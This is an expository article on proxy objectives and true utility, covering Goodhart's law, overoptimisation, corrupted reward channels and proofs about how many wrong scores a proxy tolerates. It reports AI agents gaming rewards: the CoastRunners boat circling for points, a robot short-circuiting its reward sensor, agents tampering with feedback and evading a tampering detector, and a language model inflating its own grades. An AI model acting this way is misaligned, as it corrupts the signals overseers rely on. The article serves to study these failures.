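# Proxy objectives as approximations of true utility: how their error varies across actions and how much optimisation they tolerate

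## Proxies, true utility and the error between them

A proxy objective is a score that a person, organisation or machine maximises in place of the real goal. For example, governments that want schools to educate compare them by test scores, and universities that want good research count publications. People use proxies because they have to make decisions, and what they value has many parts, some of them hard or impossible to observe. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* describes an academic department that maximises its publication count. At first the count and the quality of the research rise together. But time is limited, so the staff begin to sacrifice whatever the count leaves out. Eventually they flood journals with variations of one paper, which raises the count further but makes the research worse.

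Developers also train language models on proxies, because they cannot write down everything they want from an answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes three common scores: the output of a model fitted to human comparisons between answers, a rating from another AI system, and the result of an automatic check such as a unit test. Each reduces many qualities to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can get the same score.

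### True utility, proxy and error

Let V(a) be the true utility of an action a: how good the action, or its outcome, really is. Let U(a) be the proxy, the function that the agent can compute and therefore maximises. The error is the difference between them:

X(a) = U(a) − V(a)

A positive error means the proxy overrates the action. For the department, a year spent splitting one result into five papers has a large positive error, and a year spent on one slow, important paper has a negative error. Sign conventions and notation vary in the literature. Wang and colleagues define the "proxy gap" as V − U, and *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses U for the true function and V for the proxy.

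The agent usually cannot measure V directly, and often nobody can. Researchers estimate it with a better instrument than the proxy, such as expert review or a separate set of tests. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) asks researchers to state what this instrument measures and not to treat it as an oracle.

The base distribution gives the probability of each action before any optimisation, such as what the staff would have written if nobody had been counting, or what a language model produces before tuning. Optimisation pressure is how strongly the agent's choices shift from the base distribution towards high proxy scores. Regret is the true utility of the best available action minus that of the action chosen. Neth calls this the ideal proxy loss and also defines an actual proxy loss, which uses the status quo as its baseline. The two losses can have opposite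 signs, because an agent that maximises a mediocre proxy may fall well short of the best action and still improve on the status quo.

### Why the two functions need a common scale

The subtraction U − V makes sense only if both functions use the same units, and decision theory does not supply any. It normally fixes a utility function only up to a positive affine transformation. If V represents someone's values, so does aV + b for any positive a and any b, because both lead to the same choices. Celsius and Fahrenheit are likewise two scales for temperature. If V runs from 0 to 1 and U is an exam mark out of 100, the "error" is roughly the mark itself. Marking the same exam out of 200 roughly doubles the error, although the exam is as informative as before.

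Wahi defines the gap between proxy and true reward only when the two have a declared common scale, and warns against comparing gaps across unrelated benchmarks. One practical remedy is to rescale U to fit V as closely as possible on ordinary actions before measuring the errors.

Even on a common scale, the size of an error tells little by itself. If U = V + c for some constant c, the proxy is wrong about every action and ranks all of them correctly. An examiner who adds ten marks to every script still puts the pupils in the right order. What does harm is a difference in error between actions that compete with each other. The proxy ranks a worse action a above a better action b exactly when

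X(a) − X(b) > V(b) − V(a),

that is, when the extra overrating of a exceeds the true advantage of b. Small uneven errors can therefore swap actions that are nearly equal in value, at little cost. To put a bad action above a good one, the errors have to differ by a lot.

### An example with three outputs

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a very small example of a proxy that looks sound but fails. A language model answers a prompt with one of three outputs. Two are common, one better than the other, and the third is a rare "hack" that gets most of its score from a spurious feature. The proxy is 60% true value and 40% spurious feature, and the hack has the highest possible value of that feature.

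| Output | Base probability | True utility V | Proxy U | U on V's scale | Error X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Fair | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Hack | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.54 |

The last two columns apply the remedy just described. Direct subtraction gives errors of −0.28, −0.12 and +0.24, partly because U is on a compressed scale. Stretching U to (15U − 3)/7 changes no ranking and makes the proxy exact on both common outputs. The only remaining error is on the hack, which turns up about once in fifty draws, so a tester who draws fifty outputs misses it more than a third of the time.

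On the base distribution, proxy and true utility have a correlation of 0.88, and true utility averages 0.743. An agent that maximises the proxy U always returns the hack and gets a true utility of 0.4, for a regret of 0.5. Fully optimising a well-correlated proxy is therefore worse here than not optimising. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a positive correlation on a reference distribution does not establish that the policy with the best expected proxy also has the best expected target. Gans chose the numbers to produce this result, so the example shows that it can happen but does not measure how often.

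### Ways of applying pressure

Taking the maximum is the limiting case. Three milder rules come up again and again in the literature, and each has a dial.

- Best of n: draw n actions from the base distribution and keep the one with the highest proxy score. Larger n means more pressure.
- Exponential reweighting: multiply the base probability of each action by exp(U/λ), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Smaller λ means more pressure. Gans derives this rule as the exact solution of the usual objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that tunes a language model towards answers people prefer: maximise the average score minus λ times the KL divergence from the untuned model.
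- Sampling from a top fraction: rank actions by the proxy, discard all but the top fraction q of the base distribution, and draw at random from what remains. An agent that does this is a quantiliser.

To compare such rules one needs a measure of how far they have moved from the base distribution. Write π₀ for the base distribution and π for the new one. The KL divergence is the average log ratio of the two probabilities, with the average taken under π:

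KL = Σ π(a) log( π(a) / π₀(a) )

The chi-squared divergence takes the average squared ratio under π₀ and subtracts one:

χ² = Σ π₀(a) ( π(a) / π₀(a) )² − 1

KL and χ² are both zero when no probabilities have changed. Suppose all the probability moves to Gans's hack. Its probability rises from 0.02 to 1, a ratio of 50, so KL is log 50, about 3.9 (with natural logarithms), and χ² is 0.02 × 2,500 − 1 = 49. If the hack had started with a probability of one in a million, KL would be only 13.8, while χ² would be 999,999. Chi-squared is the stricter measure because it increases much more when a very rare action becomes common.

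The results below, calculated from Gans's figures, are for each rule at a mild and a strong setting, in order of proxy score.

| Rule | Mean proxy score | Mean true utility | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.552 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |
| Best of 4 | 0.613 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Exponential, λ = 0.04 | 0.617 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Top half | 0.621 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Top 4% | 0.630 | 0.65 | 1.6 | 12 |
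| Exponential, λ = 0.005 | 0.634 | 0.55 | 2.3 | 23 |
| Best of 100 | 0.637 | 0.47 | 3.1 | 37 |
| Maximum | 0.640 | 0.40 | 3.9 | 49 |

True utility rises and then falls, whichever rule is used to optimise the proxy. At first the agent mostly replaces fair outputs with good ones, as the designer wanted. Once the fair outputs are nearly gone, the only way to raise the score further is to replace good outputs with the hack. With best of n, true utility peaks at n = 4 and is below that of the base distribution from n = 19. The region past the peak is called overoptimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the regime where a higher proxy reward goes with a strictly lower true reward. The decline can't be detected from the proxy score, which rises by 0.02 between the top half and the maximum while true utility falls by more than half.

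The KL divergence of best of n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, a bound that Wahi takes from Beirami and colleagues (2025). For 100 samples the bound is 3.6, and the actual divergence here is 3.1.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms that can cause the collapse. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant's earlier post on which the paper builds, illustrates them with height as a proxy for basketball ability. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for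 the proxy also selects for noise. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer is probably no match for the best player, who is 6 ft 3. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. The tallest man on record, at 8 ft 11, needed leg braces to walk. In causal Goodhart, someone acts on a correlation that is not causal in the direction they assume, as when a person takes up basketball to grow taller. In adversarial Goodhart, other agents exploit the proxy, as when aspiring players lie about their height.

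These variants can be only partly restated as claims about X. In regressional Goodhart, the error varies at random from action to action, while in extremal Goodhart it depends on where the action lies, as it does for Gans's hack. In the causal and adversarial variants, an error estimated from observation poorly predicts what happens once the agent intervenes or somebody else reacts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of the causal variant in language models. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a learned proxy may learn to reward length, and selecting on it then produces longer answers that are no better. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that, roughly, regressional effects appear at the lowest levels of optimisation, followed by causal, extremal and adversarial ones. If so, a proxy that holds up under mild optimisation has been tested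 only for regressional Goodhart, the most benign of the four.

### Form, location and pressure

How far an agent can safely optimise a proxy depends first on whether the proxy's error is random noise or a fixed fault that corrupts the score in particular states. If it is noise, the frequency of extreme values matters a great deal. An error is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially, and light-tailed if they become rare faster than that. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it harms the goal, and find that long-tailed discrepancies favour the strong one.

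The effect of optimising a proxy also depends on where its error lies. Wahi works through a model with five outputs and two faulty proxies, in which the average true reward on the base distribution is 0.31. One proxy overrates two poor outputs that together make up 4% of the base distribution. As n increases, best-of-n sampling with this proxy raises true reward to about 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10. The other proxy gives 0.9 to a worthless output that makes up half of the base distribution, so true reward falls from the start. An error on common actions does harm under even slight optimisation, but anyone who checks a handful of samples will find it. When the error is on rare actions, optimisation can produce real gains first, but testing can easily miss the error because those actions seldom appear in the samples.

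No single figure can be given for how much optimisation pressure a proxy allows, because the curve of true utility against pressure need not have a peak. Wahi reports four shapes from work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) on selection among sampled outputs: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by recovery. Setting a limit on pressure therefore requires either assumptions about the error, which yield a guarantee in terms of KL, χ² or the fraction q, or measurements of true utility during optimisation.

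## Corruption that depends on the state

An agent can average out random noise by repeating a measurement, but a fixed fault gives the same wrong score on every visit to a state, so repetition only makes the agent more confident in that score. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) modelled such faults in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* and worked out what an agent can still learn despite them.

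### The corruption function

The model extends the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of reinforcement learning. At each step the agent is in one of finitely many states and takes an action, which sets the probabilities of the next state. Every state s has a true reward V(s) between 0 and 1. In the ordinary process the agent sees that reward. Here it sees

U(s) = C(s, V(s)).

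The corruption function C takes the state and the true reward and returns the observed reward. In most states it returns the true reward unchanged. In a corrupt state it can return any reward, so the error can be as large as 1. The agent knows neither V nor C.

The best-known example is in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players normally try to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players. In the model, V depends on the boat's final position or time and is 0 on the loop. C raises the reward on the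 loop and leaves it unchanged on the rest of the course.

In a second example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. Here C(shower, r) = 1 for every true reward r, so no number of readings taken in the shower can reveal r. In a third example, the agent hijacks its reward channel and sets the signal to the maximum. Every state in which it controls the channel is then corrupt.

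These faults have different causes. In the boat race, the game counts exactly what its programmers told it to count. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) separates such cases from tampering with the measurement because the remedies differ. A badly specified score needs a better specification, while tampering calls for a design in which the agent cannot control its reward signal. Everitt and colleagues treat them together because in each case the agent sees U but should maximise V.

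Another line of work assumes that corruption affects individual samples rather than whole states. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025), each reward comes from the true distribution or, with some probability, from an adversary. Every state therefore still produces some uncorrupted samples that a robust learner can use, whereas the shower produces none.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

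Suppose the agent knows nothing about V or C, so that every reward function and every corruption function is possible. Regret is now the true reward that the best policy would have collected over t steps minus what the agent collected. The theorem is that every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest regret any policy can have in any world.

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image.

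1. Take any world with true reward V and corruption C. In its mirror world the true reward is V′(s) = 1 − V(s) and the corruption function is C′(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x). The theorem assumes evenly spaced reward levels from 0 to 1, so the mirrored rewards are also allowed.
2. The observed reward in the mirror world is C′(s, 1 − V(s)) = C(s, V(s)), the same as in the original. A policy chooses actions from the states and observed rewards so far, so it behaves identically in both worlds.
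3. At every step the two true rewards add up to 1. If the policy collects a total of G in the original world, it collects t − G in the mirror world.
4. Let M be the highest total that any policy can get in the original world and m the lowest. The highest total in the mirror world is then t − m.
5. The policy's regret is M − G in the original world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.
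6. M − m is also the regret of the worst policy in the original world. Choosing the world where this gap is largest gives the theorem.

Suppose a robot can spend its time in the shower or in the kitchen, where it bakes cakes, and gets a reading of 1 in both rooms. In one possible world, the shower's true value is 0 and the kitchen's is 1. In the other, these values are reversed. If the robot spends 100 steps in the shower, its regret is 100 in the first world and 0 in the second. If it spends them in the kitchen, its regret is 0 in the first and 100 in the second. Splitting the time evenly gives a regret of 50 in either world, and no strategy has a lower worst-case regret. More experience does not help, because the readings are the same in both worlds.

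The theorem is unsurprising in one respect, since the observed reward has no connection with the true one if any form of corruption is possible. It is useful because it shows that any guarantee requires specifying how the two are connected.

### Limits on the corruption

Everitt and colleagues make two assumptions. First, some states may be safe, meaning that the observed reward there is always right, as in a laboratory where engineers have checked the sensors. Second, at most k of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt, and the agent does not know which.

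The limit of k corrupt states already rules out many mirror worlds. Unless a state's true reward is exactly one half, its reading must be wrong in at least one of the two worlds. If more than 2k states have a true reward other than one half, at least one of the worlds has more than k corrupt states and violates the limit.

The authors reject the more familiar assumption that the observed and true rewards never differ by more than some small ε, because all their examples violate it. In the shower example, the observed reward is 1 and the true reward is about 0, so ε would have to be about 1, which allows any error at all. They instead cap the number of corrupt states, which limits how common errors are but not how large they can be.

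Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, instead restrict the form the error can take. They assume a known distance between states that limits how much the true rewards of any two states can differ. They also assume that corrupt states violate this limit more than uncorrupted ones do. Their algorithm ranks states by the size or number of their violations and removes the worst until no violations remain.

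In a test on a five-by-five grid, two corners showed a reward of 11 but had a true reward of 6. An ordinary learner headed for one of those corners and averaged a true reward of 48. With the filter, it averaged 64, as much as a learner that saw the true rewards, but it needed about 1.8 times as many episodes. The method requires someone to supply the right distance. It also requires faults to be isolated, because a broad region of inflated readings that fades gradually at its edges has no spike to detect.

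### Why knowing about the corruption is not enough

An agent that knows its reward may be corrupt could treat the rewards it observes as evidence about V. It would assign a probability to every possible world, update by Bayes' rule, and maximise expected true reward. Everitt and colleagues proved that such an agent can still have near-maximal regret, just like one that maximises the observed reward.

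The proof is for environments made deliberately easy. The agent can get from any state to any other, so it never gets trapped, and it can stay in any state. High rewards are common, with at least half the risky states worth 0.5 or more, at least a tenth worth 0.9 or more, and so on.

Suppose an agent has visited all ten risky states and their readings were 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. Later visits give the same readings, so it has nothing more to learn. It settles in the state with the highest expected true reward, say the one that reads 1.0. But everything it has seen also fits a world where that state is really worth 0.1, the state that reads 0.1 is really worth 1, and the other eight readings are correct. Only two states are corrupt in this world, and high rewards are as common as the assumption requires. There, the agent stays put and loses 0.9 per step forever. With n risky states the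 loss is 1 − 1/n per step, which approaches the maximum of 1 as n grows.

Making the agent more suspicious of its reward readings does not solve the problem. An agent that distrusts readings of 1.0 may prefer a state with a reading of 0.9, but in another possible world that state is the bad one. The argument applies whenever the agent ends up with a single favourite state, which happens under almost every prior.

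This is a worst-case result, so its importance depends on how likely such worlds are. If the agent's prior is right, its choice is the best available on average. I would not rely heavily on that defence because, as the paper points out, the corrupt states in the boat race and the shower are the ones the agent prefers. That would be very unlikely if corrupt states were scattered at random.

In the ten-state example, an agent that picked a state at random would average 0.55 per step. The same paper shows that choosing at random among the high-scoring states can keep regret low.

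### Evidence from other states

The Bayesian agent fails for lack of data. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no other reading against which to check an inflated one. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider "decoupled" feedback, in which an agent in state s can receive a reading of the reward of another state s′. Whether the reading is corrupt then depends on s, the state in which the agent receives it. Readings received in a safe state are always right, and at most k of the other states give wrong ones.

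The agent can learn the true reward of every state if each state satisfies at least one of two conditions:

- the agent can observe its reward from at least one safe state, or
- the agent can observe its reward from more than 2k states.

The first condition suffices because the agent can trust a safe state. The second works by majority vote. With 2k + 1 observers, at most k are wrong, so at least k + 1 are right and all agree. With only 2k observers, the vote could tie.

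Fewer observers are sometimes enough. Suppose there are two states, at most one is corrupt, and the readings from each state give a reward of 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. These must be the true rewards, because any others would require both states to be corrupt. An ordinary agent would see 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, and could rule out only one of the four possible combinations of rewards.

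Under these conditions the Bayesian agent's regret per step falls to zero in the long run, but the proof does not show that this happens quickly. It gives an upper bound on the time that a randomly wandering agent needs to collect the evidence. For ten states, four actions and at most five expected steps between any two states, the bound is about 21 billion steps.

Common sources of evidence differ in how easily they meet the conditions.

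| Source of evidence | Where the agent can learn a state's reward | Are the conditions met? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Only in that state | Only if there is no corruption |
| Observed human actions | Mostly in states a few steps away | Often not, as there may be too few observers |
| Stories about what people value | Wherever the agent can receive stories | Plausibly, through many observers |
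| Supervisor evaluations | In a safe state such as the laboratory | Plausibly, through one safe observer |

Learning from human actions is the borderline case. Everitt and colleagues construct an example with two states in which a person's actions have an effect only in the second, which is corrupt. The agent always perceives the person as trying to stay there. This could be because the person wants to stay, or because the person wants to leave and the agent misperceives the action. The person succeeds half the time in either case, so both explanations predict the same observations. If the agent considers corruption the less likely explanation, it stays in the second state forever, with maximum regret.

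The majority vote also assumes that the observers do not share an error. A supervisor with a consistent bias gives the same wrong evaluation wherever the agent asks for one, and the authors say that such errors probably need different assumptions. The boat race has this problem too, because the game's score would give the loop too many points even if the agent read it from another part of the course. The agent would need a different kind of evidence, such as a person's judgement of whether the boat is winning. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough.

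Even decisive evidence helps an agent only if the agent uses it correctly. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) turns the mirror worlds into a game for language models. One of two buttons pays a point, and after four rounds the reported payouts may flip, either because the buttons swapped or because the reports became inverted. The prompt then includes one verified result, which is enough to determine whether the reports are accurate. Qwen2.5-72B identified inverted reports every time, but it also judged accurate reports to be inverted in 38% of cases where nothing had changed and 58% of cases where the buttons had swapped. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they might do better if they could reason in writing first.

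### Tampering, hidden states and infinite state spaces

Everitt and colleagues assume that the corruption function is fixed, that the agent always knows which state it is in, and that there are finitely many states. Later work relaxes each of these assumptions, usually replacing it with another.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) studies agents that can tamper with their own feedback. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other. If tampering adds the same amount to every rating, it no longer favours the action that caused it, and its effect cancels out of the average update. The paper's proof does not cover tampering that raises the ratings of some actions more than others.

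They tested this in a simulated 3D world where the distance between two movable blocks stored the feedback. A standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes and collected an average reward of 1.0. The agent with separate actions tampered in 6% and collected 13.7. Part of the improvement came from using ratings of single actions instead of long-run reward, because an otherwise identical agent that asked about the action it took tampered in 18% of episodes. The ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards, so they were accurate until the agent interfered. When a trained detector was used to penalise tampering, the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and still tampered in 84% of episodes.

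Africa and Ting consider tampering when some states are hidden. If tampering always produces the maximum observed reward and honest work produces less, tampering is optimal no matter how much the agent values future reward. They trained two language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters under different reward schemes. When Llama-3.1-8B graded its own summaries and received the grade as its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while measured accuracy was about 0.05. With external grading, accuracy was about 0.20. Self-grades on summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by 0.55 when they did not, which means that much of the inflation was overconfidence that occurred without an incentive. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) describes how errors can compound when inflated grades feed back into an agent's memory. Its model predicts a drift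 towards complete corruption when the feedback exceeds a critical strength.

Sometimes the agent knows its state but cannot see its reward. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), a monitor that the agent can influence determines whether the agent receives a reward reading. If a human supervisor leaves the room, the readings stop but the task doesn't change. The supervisor may also misunderstand what the agent is doing. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) analyses what can be inferred about true value from feedback, given a model of the supervisor's beliefs. Several value functions may fit the same feedback, as in the mirror worlds, and the remaining ambiguity depends only on the belief model.

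When there are infinitely many states, the agent cannot visit them all, so it has to generalise. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents a method that screens each surprising new experience before the agent learns from it. It simulates further training with and without the experience, scores both resulting policies with the agent's current estimate of value, and rejects the experience if including it lowers the score. In four gridworlds and three simulated robot-control tasks, the agent did about as well as one trained on the true reward.

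The guarantee behind this method assumes that the agent's estimate is within ε of the true value for the policies it compares. Accepting an experience then lowers the true value by at most 2ε. This is again a uniform error bound, but on a learned estimate rather than the observed reward. For the assumption to be plausible, the agent first needs data free of reward hacking, which play much the same role as safe states. In the robot tasks, random movement supplied such data because it rarely triggered the faults. In the gridworlds, random exploration quickly found the faults, so the researchers had to collect the data in a version without them.

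## Why a few badly scored actions are enough

Everitt and colleagues rejected the assumption that a proxy is never wrong by more than a small amount, because all their examples violated it. When the assumption does hold, the damage is limited no matter how much the proxy is optimised.

### When every error is small

Suppose every action's error lies between −e and e. Let b be the best action by true utility and m the action with the highest proxy score. Then:

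1. V(m) ≥ U(m) − e, because the proxy overrates m by at most e.
2. U(m) ≥ U(b), because m has the highest score.
3. U(b) ≥ V(b) − e, because the proxy underrates b by at most e.

Together these give V(m) ≥ V(b) − 2e, so maximising the proxy loses at most 2e of true utility. The loss can reach 2e. For example, the best action might be worth 0.8 but score 0.1 too low on the proxy, while another is worth 0.6 but scores 0.1 too high. Both then score 0.7, and an agent that picks the worse one loses 0.2.

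*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) extends this to an agent that acts repeatedly and discounts utility t steps ahead by a factor γ^t. If the proxy is wrong by at most e at each step, the total for any policy is wrong by at most e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ). The same three lines give a maximum loss of 2e/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the maximum loss is 2, compared with a total of 100 for a perfect score of 1 at every step.

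This bound is also tight. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another is worth 1 − 2e, and the proxy scores both at 1 − e. Because the scores tie, an agent could always take the worse action and lose 2e at every step. Making the errors random may not reduce the loss much. In a similar example where each score moves up or down by e at random, without exceeding 1, the expected loss is still a quarter of the bound.

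The bound holds even if the agent can rewrite itself, as long as it maximises the proxy exactly. An agent that only comes within ε of the maximum may do much worse later, because discounting makes distant losses small when measured from the start. By step t the loss can reach ε/γ^(t−1). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the agent could be losing everything after a little over 900 steps.

The main difficulty is knowing that the error is small for every action, since testing on samples can easily miss errors on rare ones.

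### When only the average error is small

Suppose there are a million equally likely actions with true utilities from 0 to 0.9. A proxy scores all of them correctly except one, which has a true utility of 0 but gets a score of 1. The proxy's average error is one millionth, but an agent that maximises it picks that action and has a regret of 0.9.

A small enough average error does guarantee low regret, but how small it must be depends on the probability of the rarest action. Let δ be the average size of the error, and suppose every action has a probability of at least d. The sizes of the errors on any two actions then add up to at most δ/d, so regret is at most δ/d. With a million equally likely actions, guaranteeing regret below 0.1 requires an average error below one ten-millionth.

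In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that, for a fixed data distribution, a low enough expected error in the learned reward guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, some data distributions allow high regret. Similar problems can remain when training penalises the agent for moving away from a reference policy.

### One wrong score in a finite world

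*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models researchers who train an agent until its value function U passes a test of similarity to the human value function V, then let it optimise the world without limit.

The paper defines an optimiser as a rule that takes a proxy, a starting distribution that covers all the states, and a level of power k, and returns a new distribution. It must satisfy these conditions:

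- With k = 0, the distribution stays the same.
- The expected proxy score never falls as k rises.
- As k grows without limit, the probability of a score above any level short of the maximum approaches 1, and the expected score approaches the maximum.

Exponential reweighting qualifies, with k = 1/λ, and so does a rule that selects a top-scoring state for any k above zero.

A proxy is catastrophic if expected true utility approaches its lowest possible value as k grows, for every optimiser and every starting distribution. It is η-catastrophic if expected true utility ends up at or below η. A proxy that leads to the worst state under only some optimisers is not catastrophic. But a catastrophic proxy may do little harm, because the lowest possible value is just the true utility of the worst state in the model. If true utilities range from 0.85 to 0.9, the proxy can lower expected true utility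 by at most 0.05.

In the finite version of the model there are N states, and both V and U range from 0, the worst imaginable, to 1, the best. The test allows the two functions to disagree on at most a fraction β of the states. Cross and colleagues prove that if no state has V = 1 and the states are not all equally good, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test exactly when β is at least 1/N, meaning that the test allows at least one wrong score.

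The proof uses a proxy that gives the worst state a score of 1 and scores every other state correctly. The worst state is then the only one with the top score, so every optimiser ends up there. If β is below 1/N, the test allows no disagreement, so the proxy must equal V.

In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction, one for each of two trains. Diverting a train delays it, and diverting both makes them crash.

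| State | True utility V | Proxy U | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A tester could find this error by checking four states. With 20 switches there would be more than a million states, and the tester would have to check nearly all of them to be confident that none had a wrong score.

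For the same reason, some agents would take a long time to find the error. An agent that takes the best of n uniform draws has about a 0.1% chance of drawing the bad state when n is 1,000, and needs an n of about 727,000 for an even chance. An agent that can work out which state has the highest score would go there at once. The theorem describes only the limit as optimisation power grows without bound, which both agents eventually reach.

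A catastrophic proxy needs more wrong scores when more states are perfect. If V takes at least three different values and M of the N states are perfect, such a proxy can pass the test exactly when β is at least (M + 1)/N. It has to score every perfect state too low, because an optimiser could otherwise settle on one of them, and it has to score a bad state too high. With 1,000 states, 50 of them perfect, this takes 51 wrong scores.

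This protection is limited. With only one wrong score, the bad state ties with the 50 perfect ones. Exponential reweighting from a uniform start then ends in the bad state with probability 1/51, but a different optimiser may end there every time. The protection also depends on scores being capped at 1. If a proxy can score a state above the perfect ones, a single error is again enough to lead optimisation to a bad state.

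### Thin spikes in a continuous world

In the continuous version, a state is a point in an n-dimensional unit cube. It could describe the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Both value functions are continuous and reach 0 and 1 somewhere. The researchers sample states from a probability density, and the proxy passes if the probability of an error larger than α is below β. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy exists for every V and every positive α and β, however small.

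They build it from V as follows:

1. Flatten the extremes of V slightly, by at most α/2, so that it no longer reaches 0 or 1 anywhere.
2. Pick a state where V was 0, and add a narrow spike there that rises to 1.
3. At some other state, add a narrow dip that falls to 0, so that the function again covers the full range.
4. Make the spike and the dip narrower until the probability of sampling a state in either is below β.

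The errors outside the spike and the dip are smaller than α, so the proxy passes. Its only maximum is at the tip of the spike, where true utility is 0, so any optimiser ends up concentrating on actions near that point.

The first derivation above would cap regret at 2α if the test allowed no exceptions, but allowing even a tiny fraction of them removes that guarantee. With many dimensions, the spike need not be very narrow. In ten dimensions, a ball with a radius of 0.1 fills only about a quarter of a billionth of the cube, so uniform sampling would almost never land in it.

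Testing the worst state directly would rule out this exact construction but would not help much, because the spike could be right next to that state, where true utility is almost as low.

### Whether training would produce such a proxy

Cross and colleagues point out that their theorems show only that catastrophic proxies exist. They call the spiked function unnatural and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the risk would require a probability for each proxy that training might produce. One could give simpler functions a higher probability, since learned functions tend to be simple, but a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and by choosing that language one can make any given function as probable or improbable as one likes.

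This reply applies most strongly to total catastrophe, which requires the worst state to get the highest score, whereas large regret requires only that some poor state scores higher than all the good ones. In the CoastRunners boat race, the lagoon was probably not the worst possible place for the boat, and the faulty scoring rule was very simple.

The same paper also has a theorem about proxies that reward everything people value but make the wrong trade-offs between those things. For these proxies, the bad outcome can occur without a spike.

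### How many bits a safe proxy needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer has to tell an agent about V before the agent can safely maximise a proxy. Their result covers every proxy built from too little information, on average over the possible true rewards. It relies on these assumptions:

- The proxy scores outcomes, regardless of which actions led to them. The authors call such an objective consequentialist.
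- The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent then learns everything about the environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and they are unrelated to which outcomes the agent can bring about.

The paper defines catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The "contemporary value" is the most a policy can be expected to achieve without using information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The "primordial value" is what a fully informed agent achieves by maximising a reward function unrelated to the true one. The paper predicts that this is much worse, because a very capable robot with an arbitrary goal might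 rearrange the world to suit it. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold T between the two baselines.

Let P be the primordial value and σ the standard deviation of the reward behind it. Let s be the probability that a capable agent can bring about a given outcome, for whichever outcome is easiest to reach. The theorem is that expected true reward can reach T only if

information about V in the proxy ≥ (1/s) × d(T, P + σ/2).

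The information is measured in bits, and d(x, y) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability x and one that lands heads with probability y.

The paper illustrates the formula with a toy case. Some outcomes are safe, with a reward of 1, and the rest have a reward of 0. Each outcome belongs at random to one of L groups, and the agent can reach only the outcomes in one group. The designer does not know which group that will be, so the proxy has to give its top score to a safe outcome in nearly every group.

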